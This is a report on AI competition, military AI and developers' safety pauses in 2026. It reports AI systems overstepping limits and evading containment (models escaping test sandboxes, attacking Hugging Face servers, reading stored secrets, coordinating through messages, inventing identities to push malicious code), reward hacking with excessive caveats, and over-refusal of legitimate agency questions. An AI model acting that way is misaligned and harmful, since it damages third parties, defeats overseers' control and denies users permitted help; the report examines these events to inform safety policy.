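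The wording of OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons is weaker, because it applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the directive does not require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which its agreement does not allow. This rules out a drone that carries the model on board, but it may not stop a cloud model from choosing targets for a drone that still has a connection.

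OpenAI added its explicit language on domestic surveillance on 2 March, after announcing the agreement. It also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) quoted Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, who doubted that the contract contained this exclusion. Carson co-founded a political group that is partly funded by Anthropic. A former Pentagon official told the publication that the word "intentional" could become a way around the surveillance limit.

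The department also wanted the models to refuse requests less often. A contract document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was the department's draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The document is good evidence of what the department wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

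Asking for a model that refuses less often can be reasonable. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once found that an ordinary version of Claude declined some of its legitimate questions, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. But if a model almost never refuses, the officer using it is the only one left who can.

### What the courts decided

Two courts have ruled differently, partly because the government acted under two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the wider sanctions were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had denied the company a fair process. She found no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. On the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". The judge also wrote that the department was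 "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Supporters of the department think this ruling gave too little weight to the department's practical needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product once the armed forces depend on it.

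The second case concerned the department's power to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government supplies. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

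On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

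### Whether a supplier can refuse if a rival will not

Anthropic's refusal protected its own terms, but it did not stop the department from getting a model for all lawful uses, because a customer needs only one willing supplier. If four companies could each do the work and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 41% (0.8⁴). With eight companies, it would be about 17%.

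Refusal still caused the department some trouble. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials were rushing to finish the move more than six months after the dispute peaked. A supplier whose product is hard to replace can therefore delay a use it cannot prevent, which gives courts, legislators and the public some time to respond. The customer also learns from the delay to keep several suppliers ready, so the next refusal may cause less trouble.

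When AI companies compete, the government can easily get around one company's refusal by turning to a rival. A company without rivals would have more bargaining power, but it might not be freer to refuse, because the government would have a reason to override its refusal. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because the department valued it so highly.

The sanctions matter for the next company that considers refusing. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, but it told the appeals court that the designation might lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A company willing to lose one contract on principle might still comply if it expects to lose other customers too.

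Staff have also lost some of their power to refuse. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting, after employees protested and several resigned. In 2026 nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the new classified agreement, but Google went ahead (Fortune (2026)). The Pentagon had found other companies to continue Maven after 2018, so even the successful protest mainly moved the work elsewhere.

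Rivals can make a refusal more effective by supporting it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a joint court brief on Anthropic's side, and OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain designation. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. But none of the companies made its own agreement conditional on the department accepting Anthropic's two limits. If all the leading developers had done so, the department would have had to accept the limits, use a weaker model or try to force developers to comply.

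### Whether approval at speed is a real choice

Once suppliers have agreed, only the people who use the system can still refuse. Software such as Maven's can find possible targets faster than people can examine them. Suppose five officers are on duty at all times, giving them a total of 7,200 minutes a day to review targets. They can spend an average of 12 minutes on each target if the software proposes 600 a day, but only two minutes if it proposes 3,600.

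Suppose also that the software is wrong about 5% of its targets. The officers then have to find 30 errors in the first case and 180 in the second, where they have a sixth of the time for each target. They may still press the button for every strike, but two minutes may not be enough to look for newer images or ask whether a building has changed its use. Hiring more reviewers or limiting the number of targets would help, but limiting targets would give up some of the speed the army bought the software for.

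Trusting a machine can weaken a person's judgment even when there are few targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust its software.

People also make terrible mistakes without such trust. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but some of the crew believed it was diving towards them. The captain could have refused to fire, but he had only a few minutes to decide. Better software might prevent some errors like this, so removing AI from targeting would not necessarily save civilians.

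An army could check whether its reviewers exercise judgment. If they approve 99% of targets, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. During exercises, commanders could add false targets to the list and count how many the reviewers reject. They could also measure how long each review takes and whether rejecting many targets hurts officers' careers. Without such tests, having a person in the chain is weak evidence of control.

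### Escalation and nuclear weapons

A mistaken strike is more dangerous when the other side also reacts automatically. Suppose two rival navies send armed drone boats to patrol the same waters. One boat misidentifies a flare as gunfire and shoots, the other side's boats return fire, and nearby aircraft classify the exchange as the start of an attack. All of these systems have followed their instructions, without either government deciding to fight.

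Even very reliable machines could start such an incident if they met often. If each encounter had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken shot and there were 100 encounters a day, the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year would be about 97%. Most mistaken shots would probably lead to nothing worse than a damaged boat if people had time to step in.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, has compared this danger to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. Automated trading helped drive American share prices down steeply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safety mechanism stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. Nothing comparable can impose a pause on rival armies, so they would have to agree on one beforehand or rely on leaders to call each other in time.

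The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to trust the report, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They thus agreed publicly that, in at least one area, no gain in speed justifies handing this decision to AI. But the statement provides no way to verify compliance and covers only the decision itself. AI could still analyse the warning data, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a response. A president who had six minutes to decide and saw only what an AI system had selected would formally be in control, but would have less chance to doubt the warning than Petrov had.

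China's policy on other weapons supports a ban but defines narrowly what it would cover. In United Nations talks in 2018, China supported prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which the paper it submitted that year described as, among other things, impossible to stop once started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would not cover most autonomous weapons. In 2021 China also called for people to keep control of military AI, but its armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentised" warfare.

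The American directive prohibits less than China says it would prohibit, but gives more detail on how officials must test and review a weapon. China has not published a comparable directive, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how its officers would apply their government's principles. That uncertainty can add to fears that China has already delegated decisions to its weapons.

### The military case for control

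Many defence experts think this fear is exaggerated, because commanders have good reasons to keep control. Soldiers fight beside their weapons, and a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill friendly troops, reveal a position or start a battle at the wrong moment. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later oversaw the directive's revision at the Pentagon, has argued that militaries are reluctant to use weapons they cannot rely on. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

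Governments also have political reasons to keep control of their weapons. The Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute control over the army, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that makes its own decisions. An American president does not want a machine to start a war. These motives do not depend on trusting the enemy, so they can persist even when rivalry is intense.

Scharre has also objected to the phrase "AI arms race". In a 2021 article, he argued that an arms race means rivals pushing each other into abnormally high military spending, and that spending on military AI was still far too small to qualify as one. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. A country can use it to manage spare parts or train pilots without making anyone else less safe.

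Scharre's spending figures are now old, and Hegseth's strategy shows that at least one government openly describes military AI as a race. But Scharre warned that, whatever the size of the budgets, armies might shorten their testing for fear of falling behind, and each side's faster decisions could push the other to speed up until people could no longer follow the fighting.

Commanders' distrust protects best against weapons that fail often and visibly. It protects less well against a system that works for months and then fails in an untested situation, because by then its users have learned to trust it. It also doesn't help much if the harm falls on civilians far from the soldiers who use the weapon. Distrust may also fade during a war, when an officer's only alternative to a new drone is no drone at all.

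## What developers have done when safety and speed conflicted

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their AI training for safety reasons in 2026. Four of the arguments in this report lead to different expectations about when a company would stop training for safety reasons and how much it would give up.

| Argument | What developers should do if it is right | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
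| Competition wears the options away | Shorten tests, dismiss unclear warnings and stop only after obvious harm | Costly stops before anything has gone badly wrong |
| No developer can hold back alone | Stop briefly, then ask rivals and governments to slow down too | One company stopping for a long time while its rivals continue |
| Staying ahead protects human control | Take more time over safety when their lead is larger | A leader that uses a larger lead only to move faster |
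| Competition rewards controllable systems | Correct visible faults quickly, because customers would otherwise leave | Customers staying with a developer that is slow to correct them |

The argument that a race for dominance defeats itself is mainly about governments, so the conduct of companies hardly tests it.

### The record before 2026

The early evidence mostly suggested that competition was weakening safety work. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He complained that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

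In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the newer o3. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, but short tests can still miss dangers that take time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

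Companies have also released models before publishing their safety reports. OpenAI launched its "deep research" agent about three weeks before its report, and Google did much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report comes late, outsiders can't check the company's safety tests before the public starts using the model, though the company may still have run them.

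There was at least one clear exception. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed, for the second time, an open-weight model it had planned to release the following week, saying it needed more time for safety tests (Analytics Insight). Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so OpenAI could not have corrected the release afterwards. It released the model in August.

### A study of four companies

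*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* is the most direct attempt to study how competition affects safety work inside AI companies. Its author, Victor Frimpong, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic papers, and sorted the evidence under five headings:

- what ethics and safety bodies the company had
- whether those bodies could influence decisions
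- how much competitive pressure the company faced
- whether staff could raise concerns and delay a product
- whether ethical oversight kept its influence in the end

All four companies had published principles and set up reviews of their products. Frimpong concludes that the reviewers often only gave advice and could not change major decisions when the company was in a hurry. For Google, he cites the dismissals of two prominent ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and a structure that spread responsibility across many departments. He thinks Meta tended to respond to problems after a release instead of preventing them. He finds fewer signs of conflict at Microsoft.

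It is hard to draw conclusions about cause from *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* because Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already been through a public controversy over AI. His sample includes no company without serious rivals, and competition and controversy would appear together in it even if they were unrelated. Frimpong also did all the coding himself, interviewed nobody and saw no internal records, as he acknowledges.

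### Early stops at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic stopped some of its work in early 2026, before any public incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers want. Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and restarted from an earlier version.

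By spring the company was creating training environments, the simulated settings in which a model learns by trial and error, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and returned the faulty ones to use only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features.

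Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release that month and offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work (Newstrends' *Alarm as Unreleased AI Breaks Free During Safety Test*). A safer version followed in June.

These decisions count against the idea that developers stop only after obvious harm. However, Anthropic gave this account of its training in August, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful. It also admitted that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use too long. Verification had fallen behind because the company was working so fast, though it does not say whether competition with rivals was the reason.

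OpenAI also caught a problem early with a model designed to work on one task for a long time. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept going, sometimes by looking for a way out. Staff saw this only after the company began using the model internally, because the tests had missed it. OpenAI stopped all use of the model, studied the failures and added new tests before restoring limited access in July (Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*).

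### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure also came to light in July. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards from several models to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they got online and looked for answers to the test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a customer's application at one other company and a user's account at another. Inside OpenAI's own systems, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

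OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May one of its teams saw models reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the same behaviour, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the models' activity made part of the system fail. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began a few days later. The company did not start shutting the tests down until 19 July, 22 days after the June alarm.

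According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), people kept going after an unclear warning because the leaders who dealt with the July failure did not know what the other team had seen in May, and nobody yet understood how the models were working together. A company with no rivals could make the same mistake, so although the race argument predicts this behavior, competition need not have caused it. Staff may also have had too little time to investigate because OpenAI was in a hurry. Its account contains no evidence of this, but a company under investigation has little reason to volunteer it.

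After OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a test, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). Meta reported a similar incident.

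The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of its own tests. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, a model tried to add malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge, who refused to accept it (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

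### The pauses of August

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

On 7 August the company gave a further reason for slowing down. It could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the incident, had reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. It therefore stopped all work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. This written commitment worked roughly as intended, even though keeping it delayed work on the model.

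On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). But on 31 August, it revealed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents and had also suspended cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models.

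Both statements could be true, because Anthropic had stopped part of its training while rejecting the need for a general pause. But anyone comparing the two companies in mid-August would have thought only OpenAI had stopped any training. Public announcements are therefore a poor guide to which company is more careful.

The two pauses probably overlapped, and each company had recently had its own incident. Anthropic was probably neither simply following OpenAI's example nor trying to take advantage of OpenAI's delay.

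OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after bringing in the new safety and security rules, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

### Astra's release and another escape

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest danger level but judged that its safeguards were strong enough for release. Astra went on sale two days later, 27 days after the company announced the slowdown. At first OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest cybersecurity functions. It accepted that this would hinder some legitimate work to protect computer systems (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

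OpenAI had used some of the time to improve the model. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra never did (OpenAI). This is a real improvement on a known fault, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet.

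The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, but Anthropic reportedly did not give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said it was working to widen access. Whatever the reason, it gave up an outside check weeks after the institute had found serious problems in the previous version.

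Over the next two weeks, several industry leaders, including Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Altman promised to follow Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators and said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws to work on safety. OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027 while it continued this work.

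The leaders gave up little by saying that everyone should slow down, and some of their companies' other actions seem to conflict with that position. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. Postponing the share sale was a more substantial step than calling for a slowdown.

OpenAI's new safeguards failed less than three weeks after Astra's release. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the system meant to stop the run automatically did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours (Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026)). The rules OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause a run if they could not show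 within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

This time OpenAI stopped much more. It halted the run and then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and its own testers had attacked the system further (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). This breach did much less harm than the one in July, so OpenAI had become more willing to stop. But it had also restarted its largest run in August with a safeguard that didn't work.

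### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model was different because, according to Amodei's essay, it did not follow an incident. Rojas notes that customers can still use all existing models.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, describes the company's new 14-day wait before using a frontier model to improve later ones as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

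The delay is the best available evidence against the claim that competition prevents developers from taking precautions that slow them down. Anthropic had close rivals, was preparing to sell shares, and could have started training on time without breaking any publicly known promise. But the delay was short enough that the company was unlikely to lose its place among the leading developers. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

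### Staff who objected

Some employees thought their companies were doing far too little about safety. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best (Axios).

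By August, several senior people who had worked on safety or ethics had left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. People leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures alone are weak evidence about the company's conduct. But they hurt the company, and its leaders had to consider that. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

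OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stayed at the company and argued for a slower pace. He wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He thought the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defences against other dangerous AI, but he warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted by Willison, 2026).

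On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests. Some employees thought further work could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make the model safe.

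These employees know more about the models than almost any outsider, though those who speak to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Their account also suggests that the public record is limited, because a company can refuse to release a dangerous model and still use it to build the next one. A delayed release may therefore reduce the risk to customers without slowing the race.

### What the companies gave up

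The companies made all the decisions in this table themselves. It leaves out releases they delayed or restricted without stopping other work.

| Stop | What stopped | What continued | How long | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February | Nothing for long, but staff discarded recent training | The same run, from an earlier version | 3 days of training lost | 3 days of computing |
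| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments, and most new product features | Repairs to existing environments | About a month for the environments | The time of about 150 product engineers, and of some researchers |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models, the largest planned run, and Astra work that broke the new rules | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | 2 weeks for most training, and until 28 August for the largest run | Monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it watches |
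| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments, and cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Other training | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August | No published figure |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Until the repairs passed further tests | No published figure |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Other research and all existing products | At least 6 weeks | More than 100 technical staff moved to other work, and part of its lead |

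OpenAI also had to pay for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which experts estimated used $4 million to $15 million of computing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This is small for a company of its size, and the lost research time probably mattered more. OpenAI said the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

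Every stop with a known length was shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. That is what we would expect if no developer could hold back alone for long. Both companies also called for rivals and governments to join them. But the repairs may have taken only a few weeks, in which case the companies would have resumed when they did even without rivals. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a case in which a company's leaders resumed even though their own staff said the repairs were unfinished. The failed safeguard in September raises the suspicion that this happened at OpenAI, but the company may have believed in August that the safeguard would work.

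A pause can also delay progress by less time than it lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. A company that delays one stage of training can keep improving its methods and experimenting with its existing models, and may then move faster when that stage begins.

But the estimate measures only how much the delay slows progress. If six weeks of security work prevented thieves from copying the next model, the delay would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have without it.

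The pattern only slightly supports the argument for staying ahead. Lotz says Anthropic was at the forefront of AI development when it chose its six-week delay, the longest planned stop in the table. But one delay isn't enough to show that its lead made the company more careful, especially since it had already stopped some of its work in February, April and August.

### Other reasons to stop

A security failure is the simplest explanation for why the companies stopped some work in August and September. They mainly stopped work that could lead to another escape, such as training in which models run code, and continued safer work. They would have had to do much of this even without competitors. This explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's November delay, unless Amodei was wrong to say that no incident had prompted it.

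Planned share sales could push a company to pause or to continue, because investors don't want to buy into a company whose models have just attacked somebody, but they also don't want it to fall behind. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to look more concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. If that is right, competition encouraged companies to pause but also kept the pauses short.

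Government pressure probably affected individual releases more than training. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra, and the administration was setting up a voluntary review of new models. In June some of Anthropic's models became unavailable after the government acted over their safety, while the company played down the danger (Gizmodo). But the administration opposed a general pause, so it is unlikely to press developers to stop for long. Members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, but no such law required the summer's pauses.

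Employees and the public put pressure on the companies too. More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter on pacing, and some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states told it to keep its records. Competition may have strengthened the employees' influence, because researchers unhappy with their company's safety record could move to a rival.

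This gives some support to the argument that competition rewards control, though not in the way its supporters usually expect, because the evidence of pressure to be careful comes from staff, prosecutors and lawmakers. Nolan mentions customers mainly as people who might leave a company that slowed down too much.

### Whether competition was a cause

Competition clearly influenced how the companies thought about these decisions. Both have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei compared the length of Anthropic's delay with the gap between companies, and the employees who resigned or spoke out described a race. But a company that worried about its rivals might have made the same decision without them.

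A better test would compare similar decisions under strong and weak competition, but the record does not allow this because OpenAI and Anthropic had close rivals throughout. OpenAI reportedly shortened its tests in 2025 and stopped much of its most advanced training in 2026. Competition was intense in both years, so competition alone does not explain the difference. The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI's models had become able to do serious damage. This fits the model by Han and colleagues, in which developers become careful out of self-interest once the risk is high enough.

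In August, the companies also behaved differently from players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who often became less careful after seeing a rival do so. Both companies stopped some training at about the same time. But each had just seen its own models break into other people's systems, and the players had no comparable warning.

Missing cases make the record harder to interpret. Suppose companies faced ten conflicts between safety and speed and chose safety in five. If they announced all five of those decisions and outsiders discovered only one of the others, the public would see companies choosing safety five times out of six. The record can also understate how often companies choose safety, because a quiet precaution attracts less attention than an accident. Anthropic's three-day rollback in February, for example, would have been easy for outsiders to miss.

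Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just case-by-case decisions. Such pacing would also make the effect of competition easier to study, because outsiders could see when a company departed from its plan and what its rivals were doing at the time.

Internal records could help sooner. The most useful would show how long safety staff wanted a pause to last, how long it lasted, and what reasons leaders gave for the difference. The Alabama subpoena could reveal some of these records.

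## Rules and checks that bind every competitor

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to stop training in 2026 and when to start again. A rule that bound all their rivals could greatly reduce what a developer loses by stopping. In the earlier example, a developer skipped a worthwhile safety check because a two-month delay would have meant losing 120, mainly from customers leaving for a rival. If the rival has to wait two months too, most of those customers stay. But the rule has to cover every company that could take them, and someone has to be able to check whether the rival waited.

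### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when something is going wrong, ignore or reverse what they produce, and halt them safely with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". Under Article 20, a provider that finds its system breaks the rules must repair, disable, withdraw or recall it.

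The Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so an American supplier gains no advantage there by leaving out the stop button. But it excludes military systems, and research and testing before a system goes on the market. Article 14 therefore lets an employer switch off its hiring software but gives nobody the power to halt a training run. It also can't ensure that the employer still has staff who know how to do the work without the software.

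The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and presented the amendment as part of a wider effort to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. The lack of standards is the stronger reason, because the duties bind every seller in Europe, so postponing them gives European companies little advantage over foreign ones in their home market.

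Separate rules cover the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine providers that refuse.

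### From shutdown to disclosure in California and New York

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to have a means of shutdown in place before they began training their largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York later adopted laws that rely mainly on disclosure.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in September 2024) | California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) |
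| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety policy | Required | Required | Required |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | Dropped from the final version |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, if the violation caused or threatened harm | $1 million | $1 million |

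Under SB 1047, a full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. It would not have covered copies others had downloaded. The bill also would have required developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also warned against holding back innovation. OpenAI had opposed the bill more directly over competition, saying it could drive engineers and companies out of California. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that companies would not escape the bill by leaving, because it covered those that did business in the state wherever they were based.

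SB 53 emphasizes disclosure, but it also lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. OpenAI was therefore also avoiding a possible fine when it slowed its work on Astra in August, as its framework required. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. A competitor clause is also legal. A $1 million fine is small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, because the law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

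Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would go further than both states' laws by requiring at least one qualified independent evaluator and regular reports on a developer's overall risks. The federal law would override state laws only on the safety matters it covers.

### Proposals in Washington

The US federal government has repeatedly cited competition as a reason for fewer rules. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House said the United States had to innovate faster than its competitors and "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). A later proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

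In June 2026 an executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system in which developers give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Participation is voluntary, so a company that fears losing a month to its rivals can decline.

Congress has several proposals to consider. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in the same week in June that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law (Khan 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored a stricter bill in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators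 at least $1 million a day. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

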